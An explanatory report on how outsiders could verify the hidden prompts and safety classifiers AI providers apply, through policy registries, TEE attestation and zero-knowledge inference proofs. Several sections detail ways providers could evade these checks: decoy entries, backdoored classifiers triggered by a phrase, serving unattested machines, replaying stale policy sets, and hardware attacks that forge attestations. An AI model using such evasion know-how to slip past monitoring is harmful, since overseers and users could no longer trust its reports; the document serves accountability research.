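Apple has already built a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models too large for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the log contains a hash of all the code that runs on the service's servers. Before sending a request, a phone requests an attestation of the server's software, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches a release in the log. Apple therefore can't quietly run an unlisted version, as long as the attestation can be trusted.

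Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can then compare each software image with its logged hash. The tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let anyone with a suitable Mac list the releases, check that the log is consistent and run a release on a simulated server. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code.

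In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only ledger that lists all the Google hardware involved. This guards against someone secretly adding a tampered machine to the fleet.

A software log covers a hidden prompt only if the prompt is included in the hash. Otherwise, a provider could keep its prompts and thresholds in settings that the servers load while running, and change them without logging a new release. Apple's servers have similar settings, which Apple documents. The contents list of its updated security guide, as recorded by the tracking site ConductAtlas, includes "runtime-configurable properties" and appendices on the configuration. A policy registry would need a separate entry for each such setting.

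### What the entries would look like

The teacher's provider could log every prompt template, classifier version, threshold and routing rule before using it. An outsider would see something like this invented extract:

| Entry | Kind | Category | In force from | Commitment |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Classifier | Chemistry | 3 March | 9c41… |
| 213 | Threshold | Chemistry | 3 March | e07a… |
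| 214 | Prompt template | Chemistry | 3 March | 5b2f… |
| 215 | Routing rule | Cybersecurity | 10 March | 18d6… |
| 216 | Threshold | Chemistry | 28 April | c3e9… |

The commitments need salts, above all for thresholds, since a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values.

A receipt that openly pointed to entry 214 would reveal that the chemistry reminder had been used. To avoid this, the provider can also log policy sets, each listing all the entries in force at one time. Every receipt openly identifies the current set, and its salted commitment records which entry, if any, affected the answer. If the provider later opens that commitment for the teacher, she can ask for proof that entry 214 was in the log before her conversation. Her receipt should include the log's root at the time, signed by the witnesses, because otherwise the provider could add a suitable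 entry later and backdate it.

Suppose the teacher got her guarded answer on 5 May. She could see from the registry that the chemistry threshold had changed a week earlier, but not whether it had gone up or down. If her colleague's receipt listed a different policy set, they would know that they had been under different rules. This can happen for innocent reasons, as when Anthropic's updated biology classifier reached some customers before others. With a registry, any two of those customers could have seen which version each was using. A registry would not reveal differences in treatment under a shared rule, such as one that is more lenient with verified scientists.

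Outsiders could also count the policies in each category and see when the provider changed them. xAI's three edits to Grok's prompt in one week of July 2025 would have appeared as three dated entries. The dates would also help attackers a little. Someone whose requests failed earlier in April could see a policy change dated 28 April and try them again, although she could also have detected the change by resending one request a day. Dates can also embarrass a company, for instance if a new "copyright" entry appears a few days after a lawsuit.

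The comparison with web certificates fails because a hash hides the policy's contents. Google recognised the bad certificate because it was for "google.com" and Google knew it hadn't asked for one. Nobody outside the provider can tell from "5b2f…" that something is wrong with the policy. Firdani, an engineer working on a standard for secret rules, wrote in the discussion thread for *ERC-8354* that "a commitment you cannot open is not contestable, only comparable." Outsiders can check only whether two hashes match.

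Somebody therefore has to read the secret entries and vouch for them. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) grades systems by whether the company itself, an outside firm or the wider community reviews them. Apple can invite community review because it publishes its software. For a provider that keeps its reminders secret, the highest level available is review by an outside firm, which could sign each entry it has read.

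### Publishing the prompts instead

Some providers publish their prompts in full, so readers can dispute the wording as well as see that it has changed. xAI began doing so after an incident on 14 May 2025, when its chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. Engadget reported the incident in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, and The Decoder noted that it had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The company said that the change had bypassed its code review, according to Neowin, and it promised tighter controls and put Grok's prompts on GitHub.

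Two months later this arrangement failed its first serious test. In explaining antisemitic posts by Grok, xAI quoted a line from the prompt that told Grok it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line wasn't in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to update the page automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

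Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates, but users would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. A registry with receipts would do more here, even if all the wording stayed secret. If xAI had opened the receipt for one of the offending posts, it could have checked whether the prompt matched a dated entry. If none matched, xAI would have had a record of an unregistered prompt to investigate.

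Even a prompt that the provider publishes promptly and honestly can still leave out some of what the model is told. xAI's published prompts are mostly written in Jinja, a language for templates, which are texts with gaps that software fills in for each request. A template might contain the sentence "Today's date is" followed by a gap called *date*, and at the end another gap called *notes*. Readers can guess what fills the first gap, but the second could hold nothing, the user's saved preferences or a paragraph telling the model to defend the company's owner. The published template would look the same in every case. Templates can also contain conditions, so readers might see that certain users get an extra paragraph without being able to tell who those users are.

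A template's hash covers the gaps but not the text that fills them, so the provider also has to register the permitted contents of each gap. The provider can do this easily when a gap has a few set values, such as the name of a subscription plan, but not when it holds search results or a user's saved memories, which nobody knows in advance. For those gaps, the receipt has to commit to the finished text that reached the model and record where each part came from.

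A provider could combine the two approaches by publishing the harmless majority of its prompts beside their hashes and keeping only the sensitive entries closed. Readers could then see how much it was holding back.

### A draft standard for secret rules

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes a standard for AI agents that carry out transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain on which programs can hold and spend money. An agent's operator may want to screen its transactions with secret rules, as card companies do with their fraud rules, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide." The draft standard governs what an agent may do, not what a provider adds to a chatbot's input, but the registration problem is the same.

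The operator registers a hash of its rules under a version number. It must add each new version as a separate entry and never overwrite an old one, so an auditor can later check a decision against the rules that applied at the time. Each decision comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the registered rules produced it. When the system refuses an action, it also reports whether a rule forbade the action, no rule permitted it, or the system couldn't evaluate it. This category disclosure is helpful because an honest user would respond differently to each reason.

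Fatonie and colleagues salt the hash only when the rules are simple enough to guess. They argue that salting would otherwise stop even an auditor who holds the rules from checking the hash. This argument is weak because the operator can give the auditor the salt along with the rules, and the draft already relies on that for simple rules. A provider registering short reminders should salt every hash.

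The draft also lets an old version stay valid for a set time after a new one replaces it, because copies of the registry on other blockchains take time to update. During that time, a rule the operator has removed can still authorise actions. AI providers have the same problem when they update thousands of servers, and could handle it by stating in the registry when each old policy set expires.

People discussing the draft found a subtler weakness. An operator can require each agent to appear in an identity registry, and can later switch that check off without changing the hash of the program that applies the rules. Someone watching only that hash would miss the change. The setting itself would be zero, as it is for an operator that never had the check, so an observer would need the history of past changes to tell the two apart.

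The standard is at an early stage. Fatonie and colleagues say that the working code handles only lists of permitted actions and that nobody has audited it.

### How a provider could game the registry

A provider could bury its real policies under decoys. In the earlier example, an auditor who read 50 of 1,000 records had nearly a two-in-three chance of finding one of the 20 embarrassing ones. If the provider adds 9,000 harmless entries it never uses, the chance falls to about one in ten. Certificate logs keep out spam by accepting only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority, but that check wouldn't stop decoys here because the provider itself writes the entries.

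The auditor can avoid decoys by sampling receipts instead of entries. If she picks conversations at random and has the provider open the entry behind each one, the decoys never come up, because no conversation used them. But rare safeguards, such as Fable 5's silent one, hardly ever come up either. Limiting the number of entries in force would also help, though it would tempt the provider to put more into each one.

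In the extreme case, a single entry could hold a program that does almost anything. It might add a chemistry reminder for most people and a different text for accounts on a list stored elsewhere. The provider could then add a journalist to the list without changing the hash. Fatonie and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own system, where an operator whose only rule is "always allow" can still produce valid proofs. The registry should require each entry to name everything its program reads, and any list the program uses should have its own entry, so that changes to the list are visible. An auditor could then see that the chemistry reminder depends on who the user is and ask why.

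This works for rules written in words or code. A classifier is much harder to inspect, since its conditions are spread across millions or billions of numerical weights. A provider could train one to react to a particular phrase, and the auditor would be unlikely to find this by reading the weights. She would have to test the classifier on many requests and might never try the right phrase.

Frequent updates would make people less attentive, as routine certificates did at Cloudflare. A provider that changed a comma in every prompt each night would fill the registry with new hashes, and the one change that mattered would look like all the others. With salted commitments, the provider wouldn't need to change the text, because a new salt alone produces a new hash. Two users who asked the same question a day apart would also appear to have been under different rules.

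Rules could require the provider to make ordinary changes on a fixed day each week and to leave an entry alone when its text hasn't changed. The outside reviewer could mark each update as cosmetic or substantial, so that people watching the registry could ignore the cosmetic ones. Both measures have limits. The provider must be able to block a new attack within minutes, so it would need an exception for emergencies, which it could overuse. Reviewers will also misjudge some changes. Lowering a threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 looks trivial, but it could affect many people if their requests tend to score just below 0.80.

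Independent witnesses make it hard for a provider to show different logs to different people. If the provider picks and pays all seven, requiring five signatures offers much less protection. Universities, rival companies and consumer groups in several countries would be a better mix. If three of the seven went offline, though, the provider couldn't get a new root accepted and would have to delay an urgent safeguard or use it before it was logged.

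Witnesses also check only that the list grows properly. A provider could enter a fair policy set and an unfair one in the same log, show everyone that log, and assign the teacher to the unfair set, and every witness would still sign. She would find out only by comparing her receipt with other people's, so her software should do this routinely, for instance by reporting her policy set's number to a service that publishes how many users are on each set. If she were one of a dozen people on set 58 while millions were on set 57, she would have good reason to ask why.

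## What can secure hardware attest about a hidden prompt or classifier?

The chemistry teacher's receipt and her provider's registry show which reminder and classifier the provider says it used, but not what its computers did with her question. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply part of the missing evidence, because the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded.

### How attestation works

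Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out how someone can prove that a public program *f* turned a request *x* and a secret *s* into an answer *y*:

1. The provider loads *f* into an enclave, the isolated area that the TEE creates. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is the measurement.
2. The provider passes in *s*, which might be a system prompt. Because *s* arrives after the hardware has taken the measurement, it doesn't change the hash.
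3. The program produces *y*, computes the digest *d* = *H*(*x* ‖ *y*) and requests an attestation.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and *d* together, with a key that the provider shouldn't be able to reach.
5. The user checks that the signature traces back through a chain of certificates to the platform's owner, such as Intel or AWS. She computes the measurement of the public program herself and compares it with the signed one. Finally, she hashes her own copies of *x* and *y* and compares the result with *d*.

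If the provider had run different code, the measurements wouldn't match. If it had reused an attestation from another conversation, *d* wouldn't match.

This depends on *f* being public. If the provider kept the program secret, the teacher would learn only that some program with a certain hash had run. Anything secret therefore has to enter as data, and the public program has to control what happens to it. The hardware hashes the compiled program, not the source code that people read, so outsiders must be able to compile the source to exactly the same bytes.

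### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built their system for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Many small developers run agents as bots on chat platforms and say that a guardrail, a safety check on inputs and outputs, protects their users. A careless or dishonest developer could leave the guardrail out. Developers don't want to publish their agents to prove that the guardrail is there, because the system prompts are trade secrets.

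The researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into an enclave on AWS Nitro, Amazon's version of the technology. The enclave also holds a small Linux system, the guardrail and a proxy, which is the agent's only route to a language model. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the proxy, which applies the guardrail. The guardrail, its settings and the list of outside services are public, but the developer's instructions to the agent stay private.

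A developer can therefore prove that an answer written under a secret prompt went through a particular public filter. But the attestation doesn't identify the prompt, so a user can't tell whether it has changed. The program could fix this by hashing the prompt with a salt and including the result in *d*.

To test the checks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. These trials confirm that the software detects the tampering that the cryptography is designed to expose, but they don't cover a developer who attacks the hardware or looks for a bug in the public program.

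The guardrail and the agent's answers took 25 to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5, which someone waiting for a chatbot would hardly notice. A busy provider could avoid most of the 98 milliseconds by having the enclave create a signing key at start-up. The hardware would attest that key once, and the enclave would sign each answer with it.

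The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. Nitro needs a bigger machine because the whole system has to fit in memory. The difference is about $130 a month, which would matter to a hobbyist, but a large provider already pays for far bigger servers.

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The program sent the text to an external service and acted on the reply, so the attestation covered the call but not the model that answered it. The program can check that it has reached the genuine service, but users still have to decide whether to trust that service. In the version the researchers ran on Telegram, *d* covered only the answer and not the user's request, so a developer could attach an attested "No, that isn't safe" to a different question.

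Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against it until harmful answers get through. A bot offering financial news could then attach a valid proof to misleading advice. To reduce the risk, they suggest users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good practice.

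### When the classifier itself is secret

The teacher's provider has a harder problem, because it wants to hide the filter as well as the prompt. It can divide the work between a small public program, the wrapper, and the secret classifier, which the wrapper treats as data. Suppose the provider has registered the commitment *C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *w*), where *w* is the classifier's weights and thresholds and *r* is a salt. When the teacher asks about nitric acid:

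1. The provider starts the wrapper in an enclave and gives it *w* and *r*.
2. The wrapper recomputes the hash and stops unless the result is the *C* listed in the current policy set.
3. The teacher's software sends her request *x* with a random number *n*.
4. The wrapper runs the classifier and outputs only the category, *c* = *D*(*w*, *x*). It doesn't output the score, and it always takes the same time to reply, since a slower reply might hint at a borderline case.
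5. The hardware signs the measurement together with a digest of *H*(*n* ‖ *x*), *c*, *C* and the policy set's number.

The teacher can now check that the registered classifier returned "chemistry" for her exact request without seeing the classifier. If the provider doesn't want to disclose the category yet, the wrapper can replace *c* with a salted commitment to it, which the provider can open later.

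The wrapper supports some of the six claims much better than others, even if the hardware is sound and the wrapper has no bugs.

| Claim | What the wrapper can show | What the teacher still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The classifier matches a registered commitment | Little more |
| Trigger | That classifier returned "chemistry" for her request | That the classifier is any good |
| Property | The reminder passes a public test, such as a length limit | That the test is worth passing |
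| Execution | Which reminder the wrapper sent on | That the model received it and nothing else |
| Equal treatment | Which rule and which user status the wrapper applied | That other users went through the same wrapper |
| Absence | The wrapper itself added nothing else | Everything before and after the wrapper |

A classifier that returned "chemistry" for every request would pass all of these checks. Someone has to test a classifier to find out whether it works, but an auditor could do this inside secure hardware without taking a copy of the weights.

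Companies normally use TEEs to protect their data from whoever operates the machine. The teacher's provider already knows the classifier and may operate the machine itself. It instead needs hardware that would prevent it from swapping the classifier, so that it can show the teacher it hasn't done so.

To prove more about execution and absence, the provider has to attest more of the system. The wrapper could choose a registered reminder, build the model's complete input *z* and send it to a model running in another enclave. The attested code in that enclave would have to include the software that runs the model, because a steering vector would enter there. It would also have to check the hash of the model's weights and refuse any unregistered adapter. Users could then treat the public code as the list of places where an intervention could occur, instead of having to take that list on trust.

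However, the software for running a large model is much longer than a wrapper, and companies often keep it private. Cai and colleagues call TEEs the most robust defence against secret model substitution, but add that users also need open-source software and a reliable way to check the hashes of the weights.

### What graphics processors add to the cost

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and until recently secure hardware covered only a computer's main processor. Nvidia's last two generations of data-centre GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell, have a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this mode works with Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. The hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. A user checks an Intel statement about the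 virtual machine and an Nvidia statement about the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both pass.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the text produced per second by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but could reduce it by 30 to 40% with standard software.

The gap arises because the protection slows communication but hardly affects calculation. Each handover of a job from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that made 181 handovers for every step of text generation took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When the researchers recorded the whole step as a single job, it took only 1.04 times as long.

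Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures, but academic measurements on the older H100 chip are close to theirs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8%, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of 15% with one request at a time and under 3% with 64. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

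Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a protected machine takes to start or to produce attestations, and they didn't test models spread over several servers, as the largest ones may be. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues that swapping models takes longer in confidential mode. That could delay a visible fallback if the provider doesn't keep the weaker model loaded. Even so, a provider with 1,000 GPUs would need only about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss in capacity, and a classifier small enough for one GPU might add less than 1% overhead. Price is no longer a strong reason for a large provider to avoid attestation.

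### Which providers offer it

OpenAI began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). It isolates customers' data while the model runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" that others can verify. A companion feature runs automated safety checks without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. A secret classifier would fit there, since staff would also have to rely on its category.

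Anthropic published a white paper on confidential inference in June 2025. The company's September 2026 enterprise offering takes a different approach, storing data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that users today cannot check which model answered them.

Other companies have gone further, though mostly with smaller models. The Canadian company Cohere announced a confidential version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs its models, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Apple has Private Cloud Compute, and Meta has a similar system for WhatsApp. TikTok released the code for a comparable design in December 2025,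 with a private chatbot as an example, according to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026).

All these companies sell privacy, but an attested server could keep a customer's prompt confidential and still add a paragraph the customer never sees. If the code is public, the customer can find out whether it adds text, but the text itself may arrive as secret data. To prove anything about hidden prompts, these services would need the hardware to sign commitments to them. This would be a modest change for a company that already runs attested servers.

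Attested services can also come under suspicion of leaking prompts. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion about TEEs in general. The disconnection also doesn't show where any secret leaked, and the leak could have been outside the protected machines.

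### What hardware attacks have compromised

If an attacker can forge attestations, everything built on them fails. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly since late 2025.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. It extracted cryptographic keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including Intel's attestation keys. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the stolen attestation keys also undermined Nvidia's system, letting an attacker run AI models without any protection and still pass attestation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and says that AMD plans no fix.

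De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026) describes an attack, disclosed in coordination with Intel and AMD, that needs brief, one-time physical access to the machine. On Intel's TDX, it let an attacker's own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones had only read data.

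Two attacks on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, needed no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD had already released a firmware fix for what appears to be the same flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack, published in September, that can forge valid reports.

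Other attacks exposed data without forging anything. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected machines. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidance for writing enclave software. *SKYFALL* reports recovering the protected state of AMD virtual machines, a flaw AMD has assigned CVE-2026-40671. These leaks matter less for the teacher's purpose if her provider runs its own machines, because the provider already knows the classifier. If it rents them, the cloud company might learn the classifier or read her questions.

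The chipmakers' position on physical attacks fits hidden interventions badly, though it is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers and other tenants of the same cloud. The teacher wants to check a company that may own the building, employ the technicians and have years to work on a server. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect her against that company. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the related argument that TEEs are supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. AMD has occasionally gone beyond its stated limits. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for a physical-access attack that AMD considers outside its threat model.

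Attestation is still useful despite this exclusion, because forging it physically is harder than changing a hidden prompt, which one employee can do in a few minutes. Someone would have to tamper with a server, and the provider could hardly explain that afterwards as an unauthorized edit. Having many servers may offer little protection, though, because someone who extracted a key from one machine could in principle use it to sign false statements about many others. A list of approved machines, like the one Apple keeps for Google's hardware, would at least limit which keys users accept.

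A provider can give stronger evidence by running its model in an unrelated company's data centre, since a physical forgery would then require help from that company or a rogue technician. The evidence is weaker when the provider is also the cloud company. Jin and colleagues' design trusts AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, which is sensible for a small developer. If Amazon used the design to vouch for its own chatbot, users would again have to trust Amazon's word.

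### How a provider could game attestation

The easiest way for a provider to cheat is to attest one system and serve answers from another. It could run a few attested servers for users who ask for proof and send everyone else to ordinary machines, much as it could reserve the real model for auditors' questions. The defence, as with receipts, is to require an attestation tied to every answer.

Some services tie the attestation only to the connection, which is weaker. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such connections. The user's software checks a genuine server, then sends its data to a compromised one without detecting the switch. The researchers tested seven methods of linking the attestation to the connection, and none prevented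 this. The flaw affects Meta's system for WhatsApp. If the enclave also signs hashes of the request and the answer, the compromised server can still read the conversation, but it can't pass off its own answer as the attested server's.

A provider could also run the attested program more than once and send only the result it preferred. If it had registered three chemistry classifiers, for example, it could try the teacher's question on all of them, and whichever result it sent would have a valid attestation. The policy set should therefore name exactly one classifier for each category, and the provider must not be able to choose the model's random seed.

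Attestations can also go stale. An enclave that attests its signing key once at start-up might still be using that key six months later, after researchers have found a vulnerability in the wrapper. The user's software can require a new attestation every day that contains a random number the software has just chosen. It should also refuse outdated firmware, because a provider could otherwise leave one server unpatched and use it to forge reports that the software would accept. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest firmware version that a user should accept for each type of processor.

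The policy set can also be out of date. A wrapper cannot verify on its own which set is in force, so the provider could restart it with last month's set. To prevent this, the wrapper can require a recent registry root signed by the outside witnesses and include that root in the digest, so the user can compare it with her own copy.

A provider that writes the wrapper can also build in a back door. The public code might read an innocent-looking settings file that isn't part of the measurement, and one line in that file could switch the classifier off for certain accounts. The hardware would still correctly attest that the published wrapper had run. Jin and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their own design. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so they recommend letting developers add only prompts, not executable code. A wrapper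 should likewise accept a classifier only as a list of numbers in a fixed format, since some file formats for weights can also contain executable code.

A deliberate back door may look exactly like an ordinary bug, and reviewers are more likely to find either in a few hundred lines of code than in a large system. A careful reviewer of Jin and colleagues' enclave would have to consider its Linux kernel, Python and Node.js (software for running JavaScript). Some flaws will still survive review. Miller recommends keeping attestations and code changes in public logs, so that when somebody finds a flaw, people can work out which answers came from the flawed version.

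## Can zero-knowledge proofs show that the committed prompt or classifier was used?

Relying on an attestation means trusting the chipmaker and everyone who can access the server, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires trusting neither. The chemistry teacher's provider could produce the proof on any machine, and her computer would check it with arithmetic. The obstacle is that proving an answer takes far more computation than generating it. The computation required fell sharply in 2026, but the systems that need the least don't handle hidden prompts, and the one designed for hidden prompts has so far produced complete proofs only for very small models.

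### How a model becomes a set of equations

A proof system works on the remainders left after dividing whole numbers by a prime *p*. The provider rewrites the model as a long series of steps on these remainders, runs it and keeps every intermediate value in a record called the trace. Each step becomes an equation that the values in the trace must satisfy.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying activations by weight matrices. Suppose a layer should compute *b* = *Wa*, where *a* is the incoming activation and *b* the outgoing one. The checker could repeat the multiplication, but she would need the secret weights, and it would take her as long as running the layer. Instead, a list of random numbers *u* reduces the question to whether two single numbers are equal:

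*u* · *b* = (*u* · *W*) · *a*

If the provider has changed even one entry of *b*, the two sides differ unless the random numbers cancel the error. The chance of this is one in *q* if each random number can take *q* values, and *q* can be around 2<sup>124</sup>. The provider does the heavy arithmetic and proves the result with a method called sumcheck, which uses further rounds of the same kind until only a few values remain to check.

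The whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider commits once to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a request and commits to the trace.
3. It hashes everything it has committed to and takes the random numbers from the hash, so that it can't pick convenient ones.
4. It uses them to combine billions of equations into a few, and proves that those hold.
5. It mixes random masks into the values it reveals, so that they satisfy the equations without giving away the secrets.

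The trace can be too large to fit in the computer's memory. Solberg (2026) describes *Sable*, a proof system for open models, and counts about 600 billion values in the trace of one 16,384-token conversation with Qwen2.5-32B. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

Some steps aren't sums and products. For example, a model uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Proof systems usually handle these steps with a lookup table that lists the correct output for each permitted input. The provider then proves that every input-output pair in its trace appears in the table. The same conversation needs about 700 billion lookups.

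Another problem with remainders is that a prover could pass off a wrong sum as correct. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 is true when *p* = 7. Solberg's prime is about 2<sup>31</sup>, and some sums inside a model reach 2<sup>30</sup>, so the system must also prove that no value has grown large enough to wrap around.

Rounding is the most awkward obstacle, because models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Adding 10<sup>20</sup>, −10<sup>20</sup> and 1 in that order gives 1, but a computer that adds −10<sup>20</sup> and 1 first may lose the 1 and get 0. Graphics processors change the order in which they add numbers depending on how many requests they are handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this is partly why an API can give different answers to the same question even with the randomness turned off.

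Solberg avoids this by defining an integer version of the model, in which every rounding has exactly one correct result. This version behaves slightly differently from the ordinary model. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Test scores differed less. For two Qwen3 models, they stayed within 1.6 points on general knowledge and 1.7 on school mathematics. But a provider that served the ordinary model and proved the integer one would often be unable to prove an honest answer.

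### What proofs have cost

An early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million parameters, according to *FlashProve-Next*. In 2024, zkLLM introduced faster methods for lookups and for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds. zkGPT handled only a single token, according to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that covers every token of an answer.

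*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still called the overhead of existing systems "prohibitive". In November Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove the output of a model with 400 billion parameters on one GPU.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds |
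| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Single prover | 174 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 111 tokens a second |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |

The size of Llama 4 Maverick makes FlashProve's result look more dramatic than it is. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 16 billion of its parameters, and the computation FlashProve needs depends on that smaller number. FlashProve also proves 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, so the first proof isn't ready for nearly four minutes.

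Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that an ordinary home processor can check a proof in 17 seconds, and that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes on one H100. The proof's security depends on a hash function rather than on elliptic curves, which quantum computers could break. This matters for records that must last.

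Anthropic built FlashProve mainly to detect routing services that secretly substitute another model and attackers who tamper with the answer on its way to the user. It is less suited to hidden interventions. According to Solberg, a proof under the default settings checks only one token, the most likely next token after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. If an output filter cuts the reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. FlashProve also doesn't model hidden prompts, so it can't prove that the model received the reminder while hiding the reminder from the teacher.

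Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

### FlashProve-Next and the hidden prompt

*FlashProve-Next*, also from November 2026 but by an independent researcher, covers the case of a commercial provider that keeps both its weights and its prompts secret. The provider publishes one short value, the model_id, which commits it to the deployed weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and templates, the rule for injecting text, and the rule and secret key for choosing tokens. Every proof refers to that value. Given the model_id, the teacher's request and the answer, her computer would check that the answer is consistent with the committed configuration, without her seeing the prompt.

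The provider can run its usual software instead of serving an integer model, and it records the inputs and outputs of each large calculation. Later, a separate program recomputes the outputs from some of the recorded inputs and checks that they match the recorded outputs, within the rounding error that the hardware can legitimately produce. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from layer to layer. In calibration runs on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest calculations. Recording slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13%, depending on the number and length of the requests it was handling.

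To save work, the prover checks only a random sample of calculations. It weights the sample by cost, so a large matrix multiplication is more likely to come up than a small step. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the prover checks *k* samples, the chance of hitting at least one error is

1 − (1 − σ)<sup>*k*</sup>

With σ = 0.5, one check catches the provider half the time, and ten checks catch it 99.9% of the time. Ten would be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but it computes the hash that supplies the random numbers, so it can keep changing a salt until it gets a sample that misses the errors. The paper allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and sets a limit of 2<sup>−40</sup> on the chance that any of them succeeds. With 105 checks, 2<sup>64</sup> attempts have a combined chance of at most 2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>, which leaves some room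 for other sources of error. The prover makes 105 checks each on input processing, output processing and token choice, or 315 in total.

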